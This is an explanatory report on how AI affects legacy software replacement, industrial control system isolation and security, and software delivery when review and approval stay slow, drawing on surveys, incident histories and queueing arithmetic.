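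The US government came close to trying a very fast rewrite. In March 2025 WIRED reported that DOGE, the efficiency programme whose staff had gained access to Treasury's payment systems, was assembling a team to move the Social Security Administration off COBOL within months. The agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in a 2016 count. In 2017 it estimated that modernising its core systems would take about five years, but it turned to other work during the pandemic.

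In 2025, AI could have produced a first translation in the time available, though probably a poor one. Checking it would have been harder. If a reviewer can check 200 lines an hour against the original, 60 million lines take 300,000 hours. Five hundred reviewers could finish in about four months, so the schedule was not strictly impossible, but they would all have needed to understand both COBOL and the benefit rules, and they would have had no time left to fix the errors they found. An error affecting 0.1 percent of the roughly 70 million people the agency pays would have reached about 70,000 people, many with little else to live on.

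Court orders restricted the team's access to personal records from March to June 2025. The orders did not forbid translating code, but a team without real records will find it difficult to show that a new system pays the right amounts.

No one announced a finished rewrite in the months that followed, and in November 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation. There is no public sign that the project got far enough to test AI translation, so its outcome is not evidence that AI translation failed.

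### Leaving the old core alone

Many organisations would rather build around the old system. Forrester's *Mainframe Application Development Maturity Model* (2026) found that the people in charge of mainframes were mostly improving their tools and reworking or wrapping old code, rather than replacing it. The study appears on a page branded by Broadcom, which sells mainframe software, so it may not have reached many people who want to get rid of their mainframes.

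Enclosing old code is also called *encapsulation*. IBM's *What is COBOL modernization?* describes how engineers wrap an existing business function and make it available through an *API*, a defined way for one program to send requests to another. When a bank's phone app requests a balance, the wrapper turns the request into the old transaction that the ledger accepts, reads the reply and returns the balance. The COBOL does not change, and the app's developers don't need to see it.

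Wrapping an old system still requires a programmer who knows where to connect to it. An AI agent can avoid that by operating the system's screens as a clerk would. It receives a picture of the screen, decides what to press or type, and repeats the process with the next screen. Banks have long used scripted robots for similar work, but a script that types into the fourth box will type into the wrong one if someone adds a box above it, while an agent can read the labels to find the right box. PYMNTS's *AI Expands Banks’ Options for Modernizing Legacy Cores* (2026) adds that suppliers of core systems are adapting them so that agents can retrieve information and carry out authorised tasks.

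When a bank customer moves house, a clerk may have to retype the address in three systems that don't share data. An AI agent could update all three in minutes, and the bank could introduce it without changing the ledger's code or risking a failed migration like TSB's. If the agent worked badly, the bank could switch it off and give the job back to the clerk, although it would have to correct any wrong addresses the agent had entered.

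Agents are not yet reliable enough for long jobs such as closing the accounts at year-end. GPT-6 Astra takes about half as long as its predecessor to do a screen task, but even the best AI leaves more than two-thirds of long, realistic jobs unfinished, as PYMNTS reported in September. Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes only 36 percent of 50-step jobs without a mistake. Agents are therefore better suited to short tasks whose results a person or program can check.

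The speed of the old system is another limit. If an agent takes one minute to update an account, it would need 19 years to update ten million. A thousand agents could finish in a week, but a ledger designed for a few hundred clerks may not be able to handle a thousand agents working nonstop.

Other problems would remain even with a perfect agent. It can't record a customer's second nationality properly if the ledger has no field for it, though it might put the information in a comment box, which would confuse people who use the system later. It also can't repair a security flaw in the old software. If the ledger updates balances only overnight, an agent reading it at noon gets the previous night's figure. The bank could build a new layer that keeps a running balance during the day, but it would then have two balances that sometimes differ.

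The agent also needs an account, which raises the same problem of overly broad rights as Kiro did at Amazon. Working around the core is often sensible, but it reduces the pressure to replace it. It also makes the eventual replacement harder, because once hundreds of agents depend on the old screens, the new system has to accommodate them as well as everything else attached to the ledger.

### Was the code ever the hard part?

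IBM's shares closed nearly 13.2 percent lower on the day of Anthropic's COBOL post, their worst day since October 2000, PYMNTS reported. IBM sells mainframes, and investors evidently feared that customers would soon find it easy to leave. Thomas (2026), an IBM executive, replied the same day that translating code is different from modernising a platform, and that the difference gets companies into trouble. According to Thomas, the mainframe is valuable because its design makes it very dependable for transactions, and this value has nothing to do with COBOL.

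Both companies have a commercial interest in this question. Thomas is right that a correct Java program is only part of a replacement, but the code has been a hard part too, because working out what it does takes up the time of the few people who understand it. With AI, much of that work now takes little effort, so the retirement of COBOL programmers matters less each year.

How much AI helps depends on how a project divides its time. Suppose the five-year, £100 million replacement described earlier needs a year to recover the rules, a year to translate, a year to test, and two years to move the data, run in parallel and switch over. If AI cuts the first two stages by 70 percent and halves the third, the project takes 3.1 years. Even if AI does all three instantly and perfectly, the project still takes two years.

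Even the smaller gain could change a bank's decision. If the project took three years, cost £60 million and still saved £15 million a year, the bank would recover its money seven years after the start instead of nearly 12. Allowing for a one-in-three chance of failure, it would break even after nine years instead of 15, which an executive might reasonably approve. But the average score of OpenAI's models for building database engines rose from 26.8 to 87.4 percent between two generations, and a bank that expects another such jump has a new reason to wait.

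Legacy code therefore seems less like a permanent limit than it did, and more like a delay of a few years. Better programming shortens the delay until what remains is mostly time spent making decisions, waiting for month-ends and getting someone senior to agree to go ahead. The remaining wait is still long for a developer whose payment rule needs one new field in the ledger.

Intruders can use AI against the old system before the bank is ready to replace it. Someone who steals a copy of the ledger's code can have a model explain it, and so learn much of what only the bank's oldest employees once knew. The explanation can contain many errors and still reveal a flaw the intruder can use. The bank has to get nearly everything right before it can switch to a new system, and until then the old one stays in service with its flaws.

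## Do air gaps keep software out of power plants and factories?

Power plants and factories have long relied on isolation to keep intruders from reaching flaws in their operational technology (OT), the systems that run their machines. These systems are often too old, or too expensive to stop, for anyone to fix the flaws promptly. Complete isolation is probably much rarer than people think, though, and many plants let some data out and some people in. The barriers that obstruct intruders also delay the company's own programmers.

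### Between the office and the machine

Engineers often sort a plant's computers by how close they are to the physical process, using a scheme called the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other American and allied agencies, describes the model's levels. In a power station, level 0 would include a steam temperature sensor and a steam valve. A level 1 controller opens or closes the valve. Operators watch and adjust the turbine from level 2, and level 3 computers keep records for the whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the office networks, which handle email and billing.

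In a well-separated plant, firewalls between these zones let through only the kinds of traffic engineers have approved. A buffer zone often lies between plant and office. The plant copies its readings to a server there, and office staff read the copy, so they don't need a direct connection to a controller. On a *flat* network, which lacks these divisions, someone who takes over an office laptop may be able to contact the controllers directly. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that attackers on flat networks moved quickly from entry to impact, while the same intrusions in well-designed networks were "slower, louder, and easier to manage".

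Outsiders sometimes have a good reason to connect to a plant's systems. For example, a turbine manufacturer's engineer in another country may need to investigate a strange vibration. The SANS Institute recommends controlled remote access, in which the engineer connects through a gateway that checks both the person and the device, records the session and requires explicit approval before any risky action.

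A *one-way link* is stricter than a firewall, which can let unwanted traffic through if a rule is wrong or its software has a flaw. The link typically has a light transmitter on the plant side and a receiver on the office side, with nothing to send a signal back. The office can watch the turbine in real time but can't control it over the link, and the plant's engineers have to bring in updates some other way.

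| Arrangement | How data leaves | How new software enters | Typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalled zones | Over the network | Over approved connections | Large factories, refineries, grid control centres |
| Controlled remote access | Over the network | Through a monitored gateway | Plants that suppliers maintain from afar |
| One-way link | Over the network | By hand | Nuclear plants, some other power stations |
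| Air gap | By hand | By hand | Some nuclear safety systems and military sites |

Nuclear plants have the strictest rules. Since 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required them to protect their safety, security and emergency systems against cyberattack. Its guidance describes a layered design in which data can flow out of the most critical layers but not into them. Operators generally comply by using one-way links or air gaps.

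In 2003, a computer worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down and an analogue backup still worked, so nobody was in danger, but the plant was less isolated than its staff had believed.

Small water utilities often have no air gap. A town with one technician may connect a pump controller to the internet so that the technician can check it from home.

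### Waiting for the next shutdown

Suppose a power company's programmer improves the software that controls a 500-megawatt gas turbine so that the turbine burns 0.5 percent less fuel. If the station spends £100 million a year on fuel, the change saves £500,000 a year. But installing and checking it means stopping the turbine for two days. At a profit of £20 per megawatt-hour, the station loses 500 × 48 × £20, or £480,000, which is nearly a year's savings. If a shutdown is already planned in six months, the company waits for it, because the delay costs only £250,000 in lost savings.

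Security patches often have to wait for a planned shutdown. American nuclear reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, and refineries commonly run for several years between major overhauls. If a plant can install patches only during shutdowns 18 months apart, the average patch waits nine months. Some plants can patch sooner because they have duplicate controllers, which engineers can patch one at a time while the machine keeps running.

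Other flaws have no patch. OT equipment can stay in service for 20 or 30 years, often longer than its supplier supports the software.

Safety approval adds more delay. An American nuclear operator that wants to replace an analogue safety system with a digital one may need the NRC to amend the plant's licence. In the chemical industry, engineers who alter a safety system have to show that it will still shut the process down as reliably as before. Even a well-written ten-line change can therefore take weeks of analysis and testing.

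Reliable figures on how long plants take to patch are scarce, but the North American grid rules give a rough benchmark. Companies must check at least every 35 days for new security patches for their more important systems. They then have another 35 days to install each patch or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. A company with a good enough plan can run an unpatched controller for years and still comply.

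According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, attackers are actively exploiting only about 3 percent of vulnerabilities, and security teams should deal with those first rather than patch everything in bulk. The rest can often wait, provided that intruders can't reach the controller, so a plant that patches slowly depends even more on its isolation.

### Springs, valves and people

Someone who takes over a controller still can't make a machine do more than it physically can. A boiler, for example, has a spring-loaded relief valve that steam forces open when the pressure is high enough, whatever the software does. Many chemical plants and refineries also have an independent safety system with its own sensors, controller and valves. If the ordinary control system lets a tank overheat, the safety system shuts the process down.

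These protections cover only the dangers their designers thought of, and they usually work by stopping the plant, which may be what an attacker wants. The safety system may also not be fully independent. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because the intruders had made a mistake, and the investigation of the shutdown exposed the intruders. If they had disabled the safety system unnoticed, the plant would have had only its mechanical protections left.

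As a last resort, people can run the equipment by hand. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, staff drove to the substations, operated the switches themselves and restored power within hours.

Many plants may not be able to run by hand for long. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reported on a SANS survey of 696 people who work in industrial security. Only 15 percent said that their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent didn't know. In a separate, smaller survey, all the security chiefs expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of the office network, but only 14 percent reported routine technical tests of their defences. Of their OT exercises, 42 percent did not require plant managers, engineers or operators to take part.

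### How many plants are really isolated?

Nobody has a good count of how many power plants and factories are air-gapped. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* argues that it is becoming harder to believe air gaps are widespread. The company sells network security, so it has an interest in making this argument, but surveys suggest the same.

In Christopher (2025), *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, the previous year's SANS survey, only 17 percent of respondents reported using no cloud services in either their OT or their office networks. Some of the other 83 percent may still have kept their machinery off the internet, since a company can keep its email in the cloud and its turbines behind an air gap. *Survey Identifies Gaps in Securing OT Access* gives more direct evidence, reporting that 73 percent of organisations let outside companies into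 their OT, with an average of 77 outside parties each. Even contractors who come in person can carry files across an air gap.

Many operators can't tell whether their systems are isolated, so asking them may not settle the question. Pogorelec found in *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) that 68 percent of infrastructure leaders could not see every device connected to their networks. An operator can sincerely report an air gap without knowing that a supplier's forgotten modem has bridged it.

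Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reported that the share of organisations with an OT incident in the past year rose from 22 percent in 2025 to 34 percent in 2026. In 2025, 40 percent of incidents disrupted operations, and in 2026, 72 percent caused downtime. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 24 percent of organisations had a disruptive incident in 2026, up from about 9 percent in 2025.

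The real increase may be smaller. The number of respondents roughly doubled between the two surveys, the questions seem to have differed slightly, and people who have just had an incident may be more willing to answer. But the types of incident are consistent with imperfect separation. In 2025, half of the incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, and only 13 percent of organisations had fully introduced advanced remote-access controls such as session recording. In 2026, one of the two most common types involved compromised credentials that worked on both office and plant networks, which a firewall between the two does little to stop.

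Regulation seems to reduce the harm that incidents cause. Christopher reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. Regulated sites may be larger and richer, though, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

Some industrial controllers have no air gap at all. In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems whose controllers were connected to the internet, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. More than 30 of the systems hit that summer were in Minnesota, state officials told NPR (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Some utilities issued boil-water notices or switched to manual operation, but in early August ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026)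 reported no widespread disruption to water supplies or treatment.

CISA was unsure who was responsible for the attacks. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) attributes them to Iran and describes them as months in the making. The attackers targeted only about one in 500 of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, but this is weak evidence of how many others they could have reached.

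### What it took to reach Natanz

The most famous case of software crossing an air gap was at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of the plant's total, around the end of 2009.

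David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together, though neither country has officially admitted responsibility. Researchers at the security company Symantec found signs that work on it had begun by late 2005, about four years before the damage they could link to it. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at one secret plant. According to Sanger, they also tested it on real centrifuges of the type Iran used.

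The Natanz plant had no outside connection, so somebody had to bring Stuxnet in. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who gave the developers information about the plant and helped get the program inside.

Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. Estimates of how far Stuxnet set the programme back range from months to about two years. Damaging machinery took much more knowledge than infecting the computer connected to it. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers worldwide but did almost no physical damage to the equipment they controlled, because its makers had designed it for the machinery at Natanz.

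### Intrusion without damage

American officials say the hacking group Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state, but China denies involvement. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies said the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations. The group has caused no publicly known physical damage.

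The agencies had found the group mainly in office networks. They judged with high confidence that it was positioning itself to move into OT and disrupt it during a crisis or war. According to the OT security company Dragos, the intruders stayed in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days and took information about how the utility operated its equipment and laid out its grid.

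The lack of damage doesn't show that the barriers between office and plant worked. If the officials are right, the group was not trying to cause damage yet. A group preparing for a war years from now has good reason not to cause outages today. But long preparation gives defenders more time to notice the attackers. In the historical OT incidents that Palo Alto Networks describes, 82.8 percent of the attackers' activity took place during an extended phase before any disruption.

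AI may shorten the time attackers need to prepare. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reported an American advisory of 19 August about unknown attackers using AI-written programs against Siemens industrial controllers connected to the internet. The agencies judged that this was probably reconnaissance for later disruption, and said that AI had sharply reduced the expertise and time needed. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests operational technology security, told Greig, "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He added that most of the controllers' users do not know they are exposed, because an outside supplier connected the controllers to the internet.

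On 5 December 2026 the FBI issued a broader warning that attackers had been using AI software since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure organisations worldwide, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The software automates the steps of an intrusion up to the theft of data, while people still choose the targets and oversee the work. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many there were. It also did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

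CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Attempts can far outnumber break-ins. In an October campaign that The Hacker News describes, a China-based group targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. Another group, which Microsoft links to the Chinese state, sometimes gained powerful access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

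None of these reports describes physical damage. "Critical infrastructure" includes a power company's payroll system as well as its turbines, and an intruder can steal payroll data without reaching the turbines. AI that works through an office network in three hours instead of three weeks gives defenders much less time to stop it, but the extra speed doesn't help it get through a one-way link.

### AI on the plant's side

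Plant operators want to use AI too, but CISA's December 2025 guidance would keep most of it away from the machinery. It describes small predictive models as typical of levels 0 to 3, where they might spot early signs of a fault, and large language models as typical of the office levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant. In one fictional example, a company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance, aiming to cut downtime by 25 percent. If the prediction is wrong, the company might replace a part too early.

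The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and to make sure the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual control. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Other reasons for caution have less to do with a model's intelligence. A controller may have to respond faster than a model can answer, and operators who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant without it.

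Under this advice, an AI model could study the turbine's exported readings and write the fuel-saving program, but people would test it and install it. The agencies' guidance is not law, though, and commercial pressure may work against it. Some suppliers now build AI into OT devices that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell operators to ask whether such products can run on site, and to insist on being able to switch the AI off. To defend against attackers who use AI, the American advisory of August 2026 recommended disconnecting industrial controllers from the internet, installing all patches and monitoring for intruders.

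### Who gets through

Isolation delays the turbine programmer only slightly, because somebody can carry the file in by hand. The wait for the next shutdown is much longer. Safety approval favours software that engineers can analyse completely. A simple program that saves 0.5 percent of the fuel may be approved when a more complex one that saves 1 percent is rejected, because nobody can show how the complex program will behave in every condition.

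A true air gap or a properly installed one-way link is close to a hard limit for an intruder who has only code and an internet connection. But a government with several years, good intelligence and a recruit inside can eventually get past it, as Stuxnet's makers did at Natanz.

Firewalls and remote-access gateways are weaker than air gaps. They stop some intruders and slow others, but skilled attackers are more likely to get past them, so they are the barriers that better AI is most likely to weaken. The water utilities that attackers reached in July 2026 had left their controllers connected to the internet, where even a programmer with modest skills could try to get in.

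## How much does faster coding speed up delivery when approval stays slow?

Suppose the bank takes 20 working days to get the payment-warning rule from the start of coding to production. Coding takes four of those days, and review, testing, approval and waiting for a release window take the other 16. An AI tool that makes coding ten times as fast cuts the four days to 0.4, so the rule goes live after 16.4 days, 1.22 times as fast as before. A tool that wrote the code instantly would make delivery only 1.25 times as fast, because the other 16 days would remain.

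In general, if coding takes up a share *f* of the lead time (here, the time from starting a change to running it in production) and becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that share work among several processors. The table gives the speed-up for different values of *f* and *s*.

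| Coding's share of lead time | Coding twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

If the bank instead halved the 16 days and coding got no faster, the rule would go live after 12 days, a speed-up of 1.67, which is more than instant coding could achieve.

The value of *f* varies a lot between organisations. GitLab (2026), which sells tools for managing and governing software development, published a survey of 1,528 developers and technology buyers in June. Respondents now spend only 16 percent of their working time writing new code, according to All About Industries' *AI Allows Companies to Write Code Faster than they Can Review It*. Coding's share of lead time is probably lower still, because a change also spends days in queues while nobody works on it.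 But AI has already reduced the share of working time spent coding. If it has doubled coding speed and changed nothing else, that share used to be about 28 percent.

An intruder doesn't have to wait for a release window, so *f* can be much higher. If an intruder spends 80 percent of the time finding flaws and writing code, AI that does this work ten times as fast makes the whole attack 3.57 times as fast, about three times the speedup the bank's developer gets. The 80 percent is only an illustration, and an air gap would lower it considerably.

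The formula gives the time for one change, not the number of changes per month. A developer who finishes a rule in half a day can start another while the first waits for approval. If the reviewers kept up, the team could deliver many more changes, even though each one still took over three weeks.

### When reviewers fall behind

Suppose the bank's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day on average. If 8 arrive each day, a change takes half a day on average to get through review, including the wait. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days, and if 9.9 arrive, ten days. The average time in days is 1 divided by the gap between capacity and arrivals, so it rises slowly at first and then steeply as arrivals approach 10 a day. Above 10 a day, the reviewers never catch up. At 12 a day, the backlog grows by two changes a day and reaches 40 after 20 working days.

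These figures come from the simplest model of a queue, which treats the reviewers as a single desk that takes changes in order. It assumes that changes arrive at random and independently of each other, that most reviews are short but a few are very long, and that the average rates of arrival and review stay the same for a long time. Real teams violate all of these assumptions to some extent. For example, changes pile up before a deadline, and a reviewer can stay late to clear them. But the basic reason for the delay still applies. Reviewers who have nothing to do on Tuesday morning cannot save that time for Thursday, when six changes arrive at once.

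AI can also reduce the reviewers' capacity, because it makes long changes easy to write. If the average change becomes 50 percent longer and takes 50 percent longer to read, the same reviewers can handle only 6.7 changes a day. They would then fall behind even if developers still submitted 8 a day, as before.

In practice, no queue grows forever. Reviewers start to skim, developers merge changes without review, or managers tell everyone to stop submitting so many.

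### What the measurements show

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) has the most detailed data on this question. It uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. A *merged* change is one that a developer has added to the shared code, though it may not be in production yet.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
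|---|---|
| Large features completed per developer | +66.2% |
| Changes merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a change | +51.3% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Changes merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Releases to production per week | −11.7% |
| Time from finished code to production | +480.4% |

In the queue model, if reviewers were busy 83 percent of the time and the number of changes rose by 16.2 percent, they would then be busy 97 percent of the time and review would take about 5.4 times as long. That is almost exactly the increase Faros found in median review time. But the model predicts the same increase in the average, which only tripled. Larger changes probably account for some of the delay too.

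The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to this section's question, but they are also the weakest evidence. They rest on about a tenth of the data, and Faros warns that the lead-time figure varies widely between teams. Fewer releases may also mean bigger releases, which would fit with the rise in completed features.

Faros also has no comparison group. Most teams presumably used AI more in the later quarters, so anything else that changed over those two years, such as layoffs among senior engineers, could have lengthened the reviews. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out any on which AI made no clear difference. It also sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about hidden bottlenecks.

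Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reported 98 percent more merged changes and 91 percent more review time in its 2025 data. Faros suggests that review has since begun to limit the number of merges. This is plausible, but the two studies cover different sets of companies, which may account for much of the drop.

Newer data show a similar pattern. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an October newsletter from the testing company CircleCI, described more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. On a typical day, runs on unfinished work were up 40 percent from the first quarter, but most teams were not shipping any faster. Automated checks finished sooner and failed less often, and developers repaired broken shared code more quickly. Reviewing and integrating changes had not eased nearly as much, which suggests that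 people's attention is increasingly the bottleneck.

Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which covers more than 130,000 developers at 670 companies, also found that faster coding was not turning into faster delivery. Like Faros, Jellyfish sells measurement software.

Survey results are mostly consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence. In GitLab's survey, 85 percent agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, and 79 percent agreed that individual developers had become more productive while the whole process had not sped up as much. However, people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, and GitLab sells a remedy for the problem it asked about. Confidence also differed from performance in the survey. While 87 percent were confident that their team could find out within 24 hours whether AI-written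 code had contributed to an incident, 34 percent of the organisations that had had an incident could not do so.

People's estimates of their own time savings are even less stable. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in one year. AI models improved a great deal during that year. Developers may have started counting the time they spend correcting AI output, or they may be so used to AI that they no longer notice the time it saves.

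The DORA research programme is more positive about delivery. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that the programme's 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents. The programme's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that teams using more AI delivered more software, though less stably. A year earlier, the programme had found that such teams delivered less. Its Nathen Harvey told theCUBE Research that code review was a recurring bottleneck and a place where AI could help. In the programme's May 2026 report on the financial returns from AI, as summarised in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), productivity dips for one to three months after an organisation adopts AI and then climbs. A dip that short probably can't explain Faros' results, which compare half-years.

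Some companies have clearly sped up. The monitoring software company Honeycomb went from about 30 merges on its busiest weekdays to about 74 by June 2026, according to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. At the music service Spotify, merged changes per month more than doubled, and the company then reworked its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes back, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* credits years of earlier investment in its internal development platforms.

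The research group Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into the public code of its coding agent, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's merged changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI. Those hours are approximate because three AI models estimated them, but the changes passed whatever review OpenAI required.

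These cases show that review doesn't have to keep a company at its old pace, although merges are only a partial measure of delivery and an error in a playlist does less harm than an error in a payment. The companies with large gains set their own rules for what needs approval and were willing to change them.

### Where someone has to vouch for the code

Many companies have less freedom than Spotify. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies, some of them under safety regulation. Seven of the companies used AI only as an assistant, four gave it limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and one had several agents working together. At four companies, staff were running experiments that went beyond anything in regular use there.

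All four companies that gave AI limited tasks required a person to at least verify the results. One company under safety regulation required two people for each code review. A team that can handle 10 changes a day with one reviewer per change can handle only five with two.

According to the researchers, automated checks catch particular kinds of fault but don't establish that the code does what somebody intended. A test can confirm that a brake controller responds within ten milliseconds, but not that ten milliseconds was the right requirement for the vehicle, particularly if the reason is in a document that the AI wasn't given. Two interviewees said that for complex or niche tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking an AI's version line by line.

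AI code review reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours at one company with its own programming languages and hardware. The company used its AI agents only for code review, and had to do a lot of maintenance to keep their information up to date.

Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, held group interviews with ten senior experts from four companies about software that runs inside machines and other equipment. They found that several of the companies had added an internal approval step for AI-written code, often with compliance staff who check licences and legal risks. The experts also didn't know how to certify such code when the models keep changing. Carmakers may have to explain software ten years after writing it, and one expert pointed out that a company can keep a ten-year-old compiler but not the model that wrote the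 code.

Companies can't keep their programmers for future reference, so they keep the code, the requirements and the test results. They could do the same for code that an AI wrote, which weakens the objection that the AI model itself may not be preserved. But safety standards have traditionally relied on a predictable development process as well as on the finished product. Until certifiers accept something else, AI-written code will have to wait for approval, however quickly it was written.

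University researchers conducted both studies, with part of the funding from an industry partnership. They interviewed few people, most of them already interested in AI, so the studies are better evidence of why review stays slow in these settings than of how common the problem is.

### Automating the gates

Approval doesn't have to stay slow. BNY, the Bank of New York, began by asking every team involved in software what would break if output tripled. Jason Valentino, who heads software engineering strategy there and is also responsible for developers' compliance, describes the work in DX's talk *Mapping the new SDLC at BNY*. His team listed every step from planning to release in a spreadsheet and noted whether people or software did it, whether it could handle three times the volume, and how developers felt about it. People now complained about colleagues' reviews, which nobody had done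 a year earlier. AI had written nearly half of BNY's new code, and developers were saving code about twice as often as in 2024, but the number of changes submitted for review and the number of releases had not doubled.

BNY's plan for change tickets uses fixed rules and hardly any AI. The software approves a ticket instantly if the security scan and the check of outside components are clean, the release falls within the permitted window, and the team has not caused a major incident recently. BNY had the idea before it adopted AI coding tools, but has not yet introduced it widely. For code review, Valentino wants AI to handle small, routine changes under rules that the bank and the individual team both set, and to send very large changes to a person. A 10,000-line change might be harmless test code, which a manager could confirm and approve.

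BNY also had to rewrite its policies, sometimes just by deleting the word "human" before "review". Valentino said that banks forget they write many of these policies themselves, and that examiners care more about whether the bank is reducing its risks than about the exact method. This account comes from a manager promoting the bank's own work, at an event run by a company that sells the bank measurement tools. But BNY is large and closely supervised, so its plans are some evidence that regulation leaves room for automation.

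An EU bank may be less able to approve changes instantly because of the requirement for independent approval. An independent risk team could write the rules for instant approval, but a supervisor might not agree that approving a rule amounts to approving every change under it.

The queue example shows roughly how much of its approval work a bank would need to automate. If output triples from 8 changes a day to 24 and the reviewers can still handle only 10, software has to approve at least 14 a day, or 58 percent, to keep the backlog from growing without limit.

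| Share approved automatically | Changes left for reviewers each day | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | Grows without limit |
| 60% | 9.6 | 2.5 days |
| 67% | 8 | Half a day |
| 80% | 4.8 | About 0.2 days |

Raising the share of changes that don't need human review from 50 to 67 percent prevents a backlog that reviewers could not clear and leaves no extra delay. In practice the share would have to be higher than 67 percent, because the changes left for people would be the difficult ones and would take longer to read.

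AI review has not reduced time in review on average so far. In Faros' data, AI agents went from reviewing no changes to reviewing a quarter of them, and time in review still rose. If a person must read the AI's review as well as the change itself, the review adds to that person's work unless it catches enough mistakes to save time later.

*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Meta employees, is one of the most detailed accounts of getting AI-written changes through a large company's approval process. It covers 25 months of using an AI system on the code of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Staff accepted more than 3,000 of the system's changes. A person released the AI's version with one click in 60 percent of cases, and took it over and revised it in the other 40 percent.

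The paper describes this split as consistent across tasks and predicts that it will last, but its own counts are less regular. In a project to replace an unsafe piece of code, people accepted 252 changes unedited and 312 after edits, so only 45 percent needed no edits. Models have also improved considerably since the study ended in 2025, so the share that needs revision may have fallen.

Who reviewed the changes seems to have mattered a great deal. A dedicated team handled the replacements for the unsafe code, and 83 percent of those that nobody edited went into the codebase. For another type of fix, the system sent each change to the owner of the affected code, and only 31 percent went in. Owners often ignored the requests until the system abandoned them and created new ones, and better code would not have solved that problem. The two types of fix also differed, so the reviewers may not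 explain the whole gap.

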